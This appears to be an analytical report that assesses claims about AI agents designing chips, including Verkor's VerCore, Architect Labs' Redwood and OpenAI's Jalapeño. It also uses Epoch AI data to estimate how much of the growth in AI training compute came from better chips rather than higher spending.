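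A model's success rate also depends on how many attempts it gets. If a model had a 34% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, and its attempts were independent, it would solve about 87% of problems within five attempts. Real gains are smaller because models fail some problems every time. Extra attempts help only if the agent can tell which one is correct, which requires good tests. The poor scores on testbenches are therefore more worrying than those on code generation, since an agent that writes weak tests will accept its own faulty RTL.

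Even an agent that scored very high on single modules would be less reliable on a whole chip. If it got each module right 99% of the time, it would produce 100 correct modules in a row only about 37% of the time. Prototypes are therefore useful alongside benchmarks, because they show whether an agent can find and fix the remaining errors when the modules have to work together.

### Prototypes from Verkor and Architect Labs

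Two startups have published the most ambitious claims. Verkor's agent system, Design Conductor, produced a small processor core called VerCore and later an accelerator block called VerTQ. Architect Labs used its own AI system to design Redwood, an accelerator for robots and drones.

| Design | What people supplied | Run on hardware | Result from design tools or simulation | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
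| VerCore | 219-word requirements and a reference simulator | None in Verkor's papers | 1.48 GHz, CoreMark 3,261 | Complex chips in 3–6 months |
| VerTQ | A short brief, the algorithm and existing software for it | None in Verkor's papers | 125 MHz on an FPGA layout | 5.7 mm² in a 16-nanometre process |
| Redwood | A specification by two architects | Language models on an FPGA at 250 MHz | 95% test coverage of every block | 1.75 times the throughput of an Nvidia module, with 47% less power |

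### VerCore

VerCore is a five-stage processor that runs instructions in order and starts at most one per clock cycle. In 12 hours, Design Conductor produced several versions and took each to a layout file. It kept the version that was fastest after layout. It also designed a fast multiplier and a shortcut for passing results between stages, neither of which was in its instructions.

The brief nevertheless contained a good deal of expertise. It specified the number of stages, how to build the registers and when signals had to arrive within each clock cycle. It also limited the average to 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. Krishna and colleagues found that without this limit the agent sometimes produced a significantly slower processor.

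The clock speed is an estimate from layout software using ASAP7, an academic model of a 7-nanometre process that no factory uses. It is about 7.5% below the 1.6 GHz in the brief, but Verkor stopped the run after a fixed number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), so a longer run might have come closer. VerCore's score on CoreMark, which measures how many times per second a processor completes a small set of routines, depends on this estimate. If a manufactured version reached only 1 GHz, the score would fall from 3,261 to about 2,200.

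Krishna and colleagues compare this score with that of an Intel Celeron from 2011, but the comparison covers only CoreMark, and VerCore is a much less complete device. It has no caches of its own, and its published area of 0.0028 square millimetres excludes caches. Nvidia's H100 accelerator covers about 814 square millimetres, roughly 290,000 times as much. Such an accelerator also needs fast memory, links to other chips and a way to keep thousands of arithmetic units supplied with data, and the VerCore project did not test any of these.

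The paper's title calls VerCore "Linux-capable", but the paper does not report running Linux on it. The requirements also omit interrupt inputs and atomic instructions, which the standard RISC-V version of Linux relies on.

Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet* compares the 12 hours with the 18 to 36 months that a commercial chip takes. These periods cover very different work, because commercial projects involve hundreds of engineers and end with a chip that customers can buy, while a five-stage core is a common exercise in university courses. In *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, Hsu later reported a similar five-stage core that reached 1.55 GHz on the same academic process, designed by an agent on a single workstation with a consumer subscription to a public model. Hsu's result makes Verkor's more credible, because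 it came close with modest resources, but it also suggests that a core of this size is no longer a hard test.

Another reason for caution is that the underlying models may have seen open RISC-V designs in training. Krishna and colleagues call this objection specious. A company that needs an ordinary small core has little reason to care whether the agent adapted a known design, but if the agent did, VerCore is much weaker evidence that agents can design new kinds of accelerator.

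The models sometimes treated Verilog like ordinary software that runs line by line, although it describes parts of a circuit that all operate at once. In one case, the agent concluded that fewer dependent lines of code would give a shorter signal path. When a version missed its timing target, the agent began a major redesign of the pipeline before looking for a simpler cause. It eventually corrected such errors using timing reports, but this took extra time and tokens. Verkor's team still considers experienced human architects critical. daily.dev's *How agentic AI chip design built a full RISC-V core*, a summary of an *IEEE Spectrum* article, reports the team's estimate that a production-ready design would need five to ten experts. It also mentions a plan to demonstrate VerCore on an FPGA at an industry conference.

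### Verkor's later designs

Two months after the VerCore paper, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) presented four designs produced by a rebuilt system that used newer models. VerTQ, the design most relevant to AI, implements TurboQuant, a Google algorithm that compresses the intermediate results a language model stores while it processes a text. VerTQ shrinks this data by a factor of 4.3 and performs part of the model's computation on the compressed form. The team knew of no earlier hardware for TurboQuant, so the agent is unlikely to have copied a finished design, although it could have learned the standard components elsewhere.

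In 80 hours, Design Conductor chose VerTQ's architecture, wrote and tested the RTL, and produced an FPGA layout that met the 125 MHz target. The tests of the whole system ran in simulation, using data from Qwen3-4B, a small language model. They covered all 36 of the model's layers but only 64 tokens of context, because Verkor lacked the computing power for more. Such models often process thousands of tokens, so the tests provide little evidence about rounding errors that build up over long texts.

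VerTQ also shows why feedback is harder to interpret for an AI accelerator. To save area, the agent used less precise arithmetic where it could, so the circuit's results differed slightly from the software reference even when it worked as intended. The agent had to trace each difference to find out whether it came from rounding or a fault. Most were harmless, but one came from an error in the unit that computes exponentials, which the agent then redesigned.

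The agent could also check its results against trusted software in the other new designs. It tested an encryption core against a standard Python library and a floating-point adder against NumPy, a widely used numerical package. For the fourth design, it followed very detailed instructions to add a feature to an existing network switch. These projects show what agents can do when someone has already defined correct behaviour precisely. They are weaker evidence of what agents can do at the start of a new accelerator project, when engineers are still deciding what the chip should do.

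Krishna and colleagues report that the encryption core's speed compares favourably with that of commercial cores. It would encrypt over 400 gigabits per second on ASAP7 under typical operating conditions. But the agent's brief allowed it to disregard power and area, which commercial suppliers usually have to consider. The adder reached 896 MHz in an FPGA layout, faster than the FPGA maker's own version, but it used slightly more logic.

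The adder uses only 437 of the FPGA's small logic tables, but designing it cost 2.1 times as much in tokens as designing VerCore, mostly because the agent spent so long on testing. The agent generated 918,000 test cases, about one for every 20 trillion possible input pairs, including numbers most likely to cause errors. VerTQ cost 12 times as much as VerCore. Across Verkor's designs, verification and meeting timing targets were the most expensive parts, as they often are for human teams.

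Human review is now the main bottleneck, according to Krishna and colleagues. The newer system could also be slow to answer simple questions. When asked how many floating-point units a design contained, it sometimes spent 20 minutes rereading the whole codebase to confirm information it already had.

### Redwood

Redwood is a more complete system than VerCore, and it has run on physical hardware. According to *Redwood* (2026), two architects wrote the specification, and an AI system generated everything below it in under two weeks, including the RTL, tests, formal proofs, low-level software and the programs that run AI models on the chip. A small version on an FPGA runs language models with several billion parameters. Running a real model is a stronger test than simulating 64 tokens, because a serious fault would probably garble the output. Subtler faults could go unnoticed, since a language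 model often gives a sensible answer despite small numerical errors.

Architect Labs reports 95% test coverage for every block. As with the counter, coverage alone does not show that the design is correct. The AI system could have misunderstood the specification and built the same mistake into both the design and its tests. The formal proofs reduce this risk only if they prove the right properties. Outside engineers could check for such mistakes by writing their own tests from the two architects' specification.

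The efficiency claim is a projection. According to Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano*, the company used measurements from the FPGA to estimate how Redwood would perform in Samsung's 8-nanometre process, then compared this estimate with measurements of a real Jetson Orin Nano, Nvidia's small computer for robots. Redwood's projected throughput is 1.75 times the Jetson's with 47% less power, or about 3.3 times the performance per watt (Architect Labs gives 3.4). Peddie, in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, also describes the project as "a prototype and a projection".

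An FPGA can show that the logic works and how many clock cycles a task takes, but not how fast the logic would run or how much power it would draw in Samsung's process, because the transistors and wires are different. If the manufactured chip used 30% more power than projected, its advantage per watt would fall from 3.3 times to about 2.5 times. The comparison also depends on counting the same components, including memory, for Redwood and the Jetson. Measuring a manufactured Redwood on the same models would settle both questions. By then Redwood would face newer competition, since Nvidia plans to release a successor to the Jetson in the first half of 2027, according to Buntz.

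Even if the projection proves accurate, it will not show that AI designed Redwood better than people would have. Architect Labs built the chip to answer one request at a time at low power, whereas the Jetson has to support a much wider range of software. A specialised chip should outperform a more general one at the task it was built for, whoever designs it. Isolating AI's contribution would require a human team's design from the same specification and a record of how long each design took.

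The evidence suggests that Architect Labs has greatly shortened one part of the process. The company says it can change the specification, repeat the tests and have the new version running within 48 hours. This is valuable early in a project, when architects want to try many ideas. But the 48 hours apply to an FPGA, which engineers can reconfigure immediately. A change to a manufactured chip would still require new masks and months in a factory. The two-week figure also leaves out the architects' work, because it is counted from a finished specification.

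*Redwood* calls the design a "frontier AI accelerator". The chip is meant for robots and drones, not for training large models, although Buntz reports that the company also sees a use for it inside data-centre chips. The paper says that a Qwen model running on Redwood helped to design the next version, and presents this as an early step towards recursive self-improvement. Another processor could have run the same model, so Redwood would contribute to self-improvement only if it made the model's help cheaper or faster and that help measurably improved the next design.

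### Designs that went to a factory

Verkor describes VerCore as the first complete processor that an autonomous agent has taken from specification to layout. Another kind of AI system had already gone further in one respect, because the processor it designed was manufactured. *Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples* presents its method, which infers a processor's logic from examples of its inputs and outputs, without a language model. The method generated a RISC-V processor within five hours. The chip, Enlightenment-1, runs Linux and performs about as well as an Intel 80486SX, a processor from the early 1990s.

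Language models have also contributed to manufactured chips. In the Chip-Chat project, a model helped design a microcontroller that was sent to a factory as part of a shuttle, a shared production run in which many small projects split the cost. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one person directed a group of agents from an empty code repository to a shuttle tape-out in five weeks, with formal verification at each layer. Shuttles make it affordable to test agents' work in silicon, but the resulting chips are far from commercial products. *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (2026) is a case study of a chip in use. Its review of earlier work with language models found none that had led to a chip in service with a record of performance over time.

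## What companies report from manufactured chips

Several companies have put circuits designed with AI into chips that they sell or use themselves. These circuits had to meet a higher standard than the prototypes, because faults in a production chip are slow and expensive to correct. But the companies publish much less about how they got their results. To judge a company's claims, readers need to know what it compared the AI's work with, what it measured, and whether anyone outside the company checked the result.

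The best-documented case is Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI developed with Broadcom, which builds custom processors for other firms. It is meant for running finished models (inference), not for training them. The table also covers claims about kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices.

| Claim | Baseline | Measurement | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
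| Jalapeño went from first design to tape-out in 9 months | Usual time of 18–24 months | Project dates | None of AI's share |
| Jalapeño's 16-bit multiplier improved by 56% | Human design | Unspecified mix of power, performance and area | None |
| Jalapeño's matrix unit shrank by 10% | Human design | Area, as estimated by the team | None |
| AI-written kernels for Jalapeño run 1.5–1.8 times faster | Kernels by human experts | Speed on the chip | None of this comparison |
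| AI changes improved AMD's GPU blocks by up to 14% | AMD's optimised blocks | Unspecified mix of power, performance and area | AMD adopted some changes |
| Nvidia's PrefixRL made an adder 25% smaller | Adder from a commercial tool | Area at equal delay | Peer review of the method |
| Google's AlphaEvolve sped up a training kernel by 23% | Settings tuned by experts | Speed on the chip | None |
| Cadence's ChipStack raises productivity tenfold | None given | None given | None |

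### Nine months or sixteen

OpenAI (2026) unveiled the Jalapeño chip in June 2026 and reported that it took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, which the company believed was the fastest development of any high-performance custom chip. OpenAI attributed the speed to close work between hardware and software engineers, Broadcom's expertise and the use of OpenAI's own models in parts of the design.

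*OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, counts about 16 months because it starts in mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the timeline OpenAI showed in August at Hot Chips, an industry conference, placed the architectural concept in late 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) dates the first RTL to February 2025, the tape-out to November 2025 and the first chips to May 2026. So the two figures are compatible, since the nine-month count starts with the first RTL and leaves out planning and early work on the architecture.

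Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, gives the usual time as 18 months to two years in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*. Jalapeño took 50–63% less time than that counting from the first RTL, but only 11–33% less counting from the first hires. It isn't clear when Ho starts counting. Using the first hires is somewhat unfair to OpenAI because an established company already has a team, but using the first RTL is too generous if Ho's figure includes architecture work.

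AI is also only one possible reason for the speed. In June, Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* suggested another reason, which is that Broadcom reuses much of its logic across the chips it designs for different customers. Ho said at Hot Chips that the compute die, the main piece of silicon, reuses some interface blocks but that most of its RTL was new. If so, OpenAI did not simply adapt an existing Broadcom accelerator.

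Broadcom may still have saved the project a lot of time. Jalapeño's network connections sit on a separate, smaller die, which Ho's answer did not cover, and connectivity is one of the areas where Broadcom brought specific knowledge, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) reports that Broadcom worked mainly on physical design and manufacturing. Experience with many earlier chips is an obvious advantage in that work. Infobae also gives an average team size of under 100 people. If that counts only OpenAI's staff, it leaves out the Broadcom engineers who worked on the chip.

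Some of the speed came from choosing an easier design. Ho says the team made "pragmatic trade-offs" and avoided difficult techniques such as stacking dies. The chip also consists largely of 64 similar slices, so engineers could reuse much of their work on one slice for the others. The team wrote more than half of the core in XLS, an open-source language and compiler from Google that turns code resembling ordinary software into Verilog. XLS could have shortened the work even without AI, but it also suited language models because it let them work on familiar kinds of code.

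OpenAI's engineers started the project in early 2025 with o3-mini, a small reasoning model far weaker than the models of late 2026. According to Infobae, the precursors of GPT-6 Astra that they used towards the end could work directly in Verilog and were close to operating some design tools on their own. The nine months are therefore a poor measure of how much time current models could save. A project that started now might get more help from AI. Ho expects future projects to go faster than they would without AI, but he doesn't promise another nine-month cycle.

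Ho also describes limits to the automation. The company used standard EDA tools for sign-off, and he sees no real alternative to them today. He repeatedly credits the talented engineers who guided the models. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as evidence that AI accelerates chip design, but they also credit the team's skill, its pragmatic decisions and a large budget. OpenAI could separate these causes on a small scale by giving the same block to two comparable teams and letting only one use the models.

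Design work continued after the November tape-out. By August a revised version, B0, was at the factory, and Shan and colleagues report that it delivers roughly 25% more performance per watt than the first version. Tom's Hardware considers this gain unusually large for a revision and suspects that the first version contained oversights. It is unknown whether people or AI systems were responsible for any such oversights.

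### What the 56% measures

At Hot Chips, OpenAI compared human designs with three of the circuits its models had worked on. The BF16 multiplier had improved by 56%, the FP4 dot-product block by 21% and the FP32 accumulator by 10%. BF16, FP4 and FP32 are number formats with 16, 4 and 32 bits. A dot-product block multiplies pairs of numbers and adds up the results, and an accumulator keeps a running total.

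Tom's Hardware and ServeTheHome report these percentages as improvements in PPA, but neither gives a formula. The 56% could therefore refer to less area, less power, a shorter delay or some combination.

*Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, a later OpenAI post, reports that one redesigned multiplier used about 15% less cell area and delivered its result after one clock cycle instead of two. If OpenAI had scored this circuit by multiplying area by delay, the score would have fallen to 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 of its old value, a reduction of 57.5%. That is close to 56%, so both figures may be for the same circuit. This is only a guess, because the post does not name the multiplier's number format and other formulas could give a similar result. If it is right, most of the 56% came from the shorter delay, not the 15% reduction in area.

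The human baseline is also vague. For the matrix unit, Infobae describes it as a design that people had optimised. Shan and colleagues write that the AI-assisted blocks had better timing and power than the "initial blocks", which could mean first drafts that engineers would have improved anyway. They add that OpenAI did not specify the manufacturing, voltage and temperature conditions behind its figures. These conditions affect how fast the same circuit runs and how much power it draws.

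OpenAI calls the optimisations "silicon proven". Working chips show that the new circuits function, but they do not confirm the size of the savings, because that requires a comparison with the human-designed versions. OpenAI could resolve most of this uncertainty without manufacturing anything, by publishing the area, delay and power of both versions after layout under the same conditions.

### From one circuit to a whole chip

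OpenAI reported much smaller gains for large units of its chip than for the best single circuit. The largest improvement in a single circuit was 56%, but the matrix unit, which does most of the chip's arithmetic, became only 10% smaller. The area of the vector unit, which applies one operation to many numbers at once, fell by 8% according to the Hot Chips presentation. The estimate in the later post is 13%, perhaps because it counts only standard cells, not memories.

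The published material does not give each unit's share of the die, so this estimate assumes that matrix units cover 30% of the compute die and vector units 10%. Shrinking the matrix units by 10% and the vector units by 8–13% would then free about 4% of the die. A single multiplier matters much less. Even if the whole 56% were a saving in area, and BF16 multipliers filled 5% of the matrix unit, the unit would shrink by 2.8% and the die by about 0.8%.

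Saving a few per cent of the area can still be valuable on this chip. Tom's Hardware estimates the compute die at around 840 square millimetres, close to the 858 that the factory's equipment can print in one piece, so OpenAI could hardly have made it larger. The savings let the team fit circuitry into a part of the floorplan where it would not otherwise have fitted. But about 4% more room for arithmetic does not make the chip 4% faster at every task, because when a language model generates text one token at a time, the main limit is how fast the chip can read from memory, which smaller arithmetic circuits do not improve.

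### Gains from an architecture built for inference

The performance gains for the whole chip are much larger than these savings in area. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the Jalapeño chip with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 on three openly available language models. At peak throughput, Jalapeño processed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt. Its request latency was also 1.7 to 3.6 times lower.

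OpenAI attributes these gains mainly to an architecture that moves less data, which saves time and power. Each of the 64 slices has fast access to its own share of the memory, so the model's parameters and intermediate results can stay close to the circuits that use them. A dedicated network handles the most common exchanges between slices. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* adds that the matrix unit loads the parameters once and keeps them in place while the input data stream through, an arrangement that Google's TPUs also use.

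OpenAI credits its models with exploring implementations, shortening design and verification loops, and optimising arithmetic circuits, but not with choosing the architecture. Even if the AI-designed circuits freed 4% of the die and the team used all of that area to increase performance, this would explain only a small part of a 50–90% advantage. AI may also have helped indirectly by letting the team test more architectural options before finalising the design, but OpenAI has not published an estimate of that effect.

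The comparison with Nvidia has its own problems. Jalapeño uses HBM4, a newer generation of memory than the GB300's. OpenAI also divided each result by the chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying the published figures by those ratings shows that one GB300 processed about 20% more tokens than one Jalapeño on the model DeepSeek R1 and 30% more on Kimi K2.5. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* points out that Nvidia's customers often use multi-token prediction, in which a small model proposes several tokens at once for the large one to check. When OpenAI used this technique on the GB300 but not on Jalapeño, Jalapeño's lead per watt on DeepSeek R1 fell from 1.7 to 1.5 times.

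Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, is a fairer comparison because it also uses HBM4. Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño produced more tokens per unit of power than Rubin did in its published results, and about as many per dollar, although both chips are at an early stage. They watched some of OpenAI's benchmark runs in its laboratory and confirmed that the models answered about as accurately as they do on Nvidia's chips. However, OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and the tests used single requests of about 8,000 tokens with answers of 1,000. Long sessions with AI agents put more strain on a system and could give different results. The report is a partial outside check on Jalapeño's performance, but it doesn't show how much AI contributed to it.

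### Faster programs for the same chips

AI systems have also increased the useful work that existing chips do by writing better kernels. Jalapeño depended on AI-written kernels from the start. It leaves the programmer more decisions about where to put data than an Nvidia GPU does, and OpenAI expected AI systems to work through the many possible arrangements.

Once the first chips arrived in May 2026, an internal AI system began to optimise kernels that gave correct results but ran slowly. Infobae reports that one kernel for attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to earlier ones, went from 0.31% to 88.94% of the chip's theoretical limit in about 40 hours. This 287-fold gain is a poor measure of how the AI compares with an expert, because the kernel was so slow to begin with. The final 88.94% is more informative, because it left little room for improvement.

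OpenAI found a much smaller gain when it compared AI-written kernels with ones by human experts. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, one of the three models tested, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than the experts' existing ones. If those parts took up half of the model's running time, a 1.8-fold gain would make the whole model about 1.3 times faster. The experts had also worked with functioning chips for at most three months, so their kernels may not have been close to the best they could write. The comparison would be easier to judge if we knew how many hours each side spent.

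Outsiders can more easily check the speed of the work. OpenAI got three models that were not in its original plan running well within two months. Shan and colleagues, who received successive versions of the software, saw throughput more than double at some settings in under two weeks. They report that people guided the early kernel work closely and that an internal version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, later took over more of it. In one case, Codex worked without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers to write kernels for a type of attention the company had never implemented.

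Google reports a similar result from training. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the models then propose further changes to the best ones. The system found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit a TPU, which made a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster on average. Gemini's total training time fell by only 1% because the kernel is a small part of training, just as a multiplier is a small part of a chip. A kernel that runs 23% faster saves about 19% of its own time, so a total saving of 1% means that it accounted for roughly 5% of training time.

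One per cent is a small gain, but Google can get it on every suitable TPU it already owns, without new masks or a factory. Kernels are also easier to optimise automatically, because the optimiser can run each new version on the real chip and time it directly.

### Circuits at Google, Nvidia and AMD

AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix unit. Its designers gave it the circuit's Verilog, which engineers had already optimised heavily, and asked it to reduce area and power. It found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. TPU engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly, and Google included the change in an upcoming TPU. But Novikov and colleagues report that the synthesis tools independently found the same simplification later in the flow, so the rewrite probably made little difference to the finished chip. It does show that a language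 model can find a valid improvement in production RTL. AlphaChip's layouts are a much larger part of Google's use of AI in TPUs.

Nvidia had a clearer gain several years earlier, with a method that uses no language model. Roy, Raiman, Kant and colleagues (2021), in *PrefixRL*, trained a reinforcement-learning agent to design circuits such as adders. The difficulty in adding two 64-bit numbers is the carry, because the highest digit of the sum can depend on all the lower ones. A circuit that passes the carry along one digit at a time is small but slow. Working out many carries in parallel is faster but needs more gates, which can be arranged in a huge number of ways.

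PrefixRL represents each arrangement as a graph. The agent adds or removes one node at a time, a synthesis tool builds the resulting circuit, and the reward is the improvement in area and delay. Unlike AlphaChip's agent, this one gets feedback after every change, and its score comes from a synthesised circuit instead of a rough proxy. Nvidia reported that its best 64-bit adder was 25% smaller than one from a leading commercial tool at the same delay. This claim is more precise than OpenAI's 56% because Nvidia specified which quantity improved and held the other constant.

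Nvidia also said in 2022 that its Hopper generation of GPUs contains nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits. These circuits are small. Even if each had 10,000 transistors, together they would make up only 0.16% of the 80 billion in an H100. Their effect on the whole chip could be somewhat larger if they sit on its slowest paths, but Nvidia gave no figure for that.

Nvidia has used language models mainly to assist its engineers. Its paper *ChipNeMo* (2023) describes models that the company trained further on its own design documents and code. They answered engineers' questions, wrote scripts for EDA tools and summarised bug reports. This may save a lot of time, but it leaves no separate circuit in the chip that an outsider could compare with one designed by a human.

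AMD is the closest to an independent user of OpenAI's method. In a later post, OpenAI reports that its model rewrote the RTL of heavily optimised blocks in AMD's flagship GPU and improved them by up to 14%. The model used Synopsys tools to verify that each rewrite preserved the block's behaviour. OpenAI says the gain equals about a year of normal progress and took less than five months. As with Jalapeño, OpenAI gives no formula for the PPA percentage, and the 14% is probably the result for the best block rather than the average.

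AMD has nevertheless put some of the changes into a design it sent to a factory. A chip company has strong reasons to reject changes that introduce faults or save nothing, so AMD's acceptance is better evidence than OpenAI's own measurement would be. According to OpenAI, AMD also verified single-digit percentage gains in key blocks of its next flagship CPU. AMD could strengthen this evidence by publishing the average gain per block and the effect on the finished chip. Outsiders could more easily repeat OpenAI's other tests, in which successive models tried to speed up PicoRV32 and Ibex, two small open-source processors.

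### Tenfold productivity

The companies that sell EDA software make the broadest claims. *Cadence Unwraps Agentic AI Super Agent for Chip Design and Verification* (Benson, 2026) reports that Cadence's ChipStack makes engineers ten times as productive. ChipStack reads specifications and existing code and builds a stored description of what the design should do, which Cadence calls a "Mental Model". Its agents consult this description as they write RTL and testbenches, plan and run tests, and fix faults. Cadence says that this solved the problem of models inventing things, but, as with Redwood, the agents may still work from a misunderstood specification.

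Cadence didn't say in the announcement what it measured, on which tasks, or what earlier way of working it used for comparison. More than ten leading chip companies, including Nvidia and Altera, already use ChipStack, and Cadence counts over 1,000 tape-outs with its earlier AI tools. These numbers show that customers find the tools worth using, but they don't measure how much time the tools save. Synopsys, Cadence's largest competitor, reported in 2023 that customers of its own AI tools had more than tripled productivity and cut total power by up to 25%. These were selected customer results, not averages.

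A tenfold gain in one part of the work would also produce a smaller gain overall. Suppose RTL design and verification make up 70% of a project's effort and an agent does this work ten times as efficiently. The project would then need 37% of the original effort, so productivity would rise by a factor of 2.7. If the agent were ten times as efficient at only half of that work, productivity would rise by a factor of about 1.5.

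There is little independent evidence to compare with these numbers. The UCSD researchers who tested AlphaChip found that Cadence's placement tool produced very good layouts, but they did not measure engineers' time. AMD, a customer, reports in *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Chip Design* (2026) that one round of testing can involve millions of simulations and thousands of problems, and that agents help group similar problems and decide which to fix first. AMD sees gains in speed and quality but gives no figures, and it still relies on established tools, strict verification and human oversight. A useful test would record the engineering hours per finished block with and without the agents, and count the faults found after tape-out, since one more serious bug could add more time than the agents saved.

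## How much AI compute has grown, and how much of it came from better chips

The AI-designed layouts and circuits that companies have put into production save, at best, a few per cent of a chip's total power or area. How much that matters depends on how fast AI compute grows anyway, and on how much of that growth comes from better chips. Epoch AI's data on models and chip sales suggest that better chips account for roughly 18–28% of the growth in compute for leading training runs since 2018, and that higher spending accounts for most of the rest. The share from better chips varies a lot by period, and was close to half for AI chips sold since early 2024.

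### Training compute

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train AI models has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010. For frontier language models since 2020, it estimates a factor of roughly 5 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP to train. Grok 4, a 2025 xAI model which had the largest known training run, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about a billion times as much.

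The trend depends somewhat on the choice of models. In one analysis, Epoch AI left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

The trend is also a weak guide to 2026, because companies disclose little about their newest models and few estimates exist. Spending on compute is a rough substitute. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But this money also pays for experiments and serving customers, so the size of any training run can't be worked out from it.

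### Faster chips, more chips and longer runs

The compute used in a training run depends on how fast each chip is, how many chips the run uses and how long it lasts. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of these for leading models from 2018 onwards. The ranges in the table run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and the shares are calculated from the logarithms, as in the invented example earlier.

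| Component | Growth per year | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× (1.36–1.48) | 0.149 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× (1.50–1.91) | 0.228 | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× (1.37–1.71) | 0.185 | 33% |
| Product | 3.65× | 0.562 | 100% |

The product is lower than the 4.17-fold growth that Epoch AI found when it fitted total training compute directly, because Epoch AI does not know all three components for every model. For the models where it does, the product grew 4.27-fold a year.

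The split is fairly robust to other choices. Starting the series in 2017 raises the growth in chip speed from 1.4 to 1.6 times a year, which would raise its share to about 33% if the other two rates stayed the same. Counting only the top five models instead of the top ten raises the share due to the number of chips from 40% to 48%. Epoch AI left out utilisation, the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. It has utilisation estimates for only 22 models, and they suggest a contribution of about 7%.

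Longer training runs probably can't keep contributing a third of the growth for long. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and it expects frontier training runs to reach that length around 2027, give or take two years. If run length stopped growing and the other two trends continued, compute would grow about 2.4-fold a year, and faster chips would account for 40% of that growth. Companies could respond by buying chips faster, which would bring that share back down.

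### How much of the growth was bought

The 27% in the table overstates hardware progress if faster chips also cost more. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much, adjusted for inflation, as the P100 did at its launch in 2016. It delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or 37 times the performance per dollar.

Estimates of the growth in operations per dollar vary with the period and the choice of chips. *Trends in machine learning hardware*, an older Epoch AI study, found that operations per dollar doubled every 2.1 years, or grew 39% a year. When Epoch AI later launched its hardware database, it found that leading AI chips became 30% more cost-effective each year. The newest estimate, for chips sold between 2023 and 2025, is 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36–66%.

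Dividing the logarithms gives the share of the 4.17-fold annual growth in training compute that each rate would explain:

log 1.30 ÷ log 4.17 = 18%

log 1.39 ÷ log 4.17 = 23%

log 1.49 ÷ log 4.17 = 28%

Spending on chip time, including the extra time for longer runs, would account for the remaining 72–82%. This estimate is approximate because it combines trends from different periods, and only the 49% figure is corrected for number formats.

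### Installed capacity

Total AI computing capacity has grown more slowly than the compute of the largest training runs. From a trend fitted to quarterly chip sales up to late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The chips sold by late 2025 were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

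The pace has since slowed. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when buyers rushed to get H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may be slowing further, but the change is not statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

We can estimate how much of the growth in compute came from better chips more directly from chip sales than from training runs, because Epoch AI publishes both quarterly spending on chips and the performance of the chips bought. The next table uses those figures to compare quarterly purchases at the start and end of each period.

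| Period | Spending | Performance per dollar | Compute bought | Share from better or cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 to early 2024 | 5.9× | 1.03× | 6.1× | 2% |
| Early 2024 to late 2025 | 2.7× | 2.5× | 6.6× | 48% |
| Whole period | 15.9× | 2.5× | 40× | 25% |

Almost all of the growth in the first year came from higher spending. The contribution of better chips then caught up as buyers switched from the H100 to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. A claim about how much better chips contributed therefore means little without its dates, because over a year or two the result depends mostly on where the period falls in the product cycle.

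Some of the gain per dollar came from changes in price rather than engineering. The H100 and H200 became 25% better by this measure between early 2023 and late 2025 only because Epoch AI assumes that their price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 while inflation reduced the value of the dollar. Epoch AI also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what these companies pay to have them made, which makes the chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

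The split was similar to that of the whole period in a more recent example. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while their combined compute doubled. The average chip was therefore about 21% faster, which accounts for 28% of the growth. This comparison doesn't include prices, so the gain per dollar could have been smaller.

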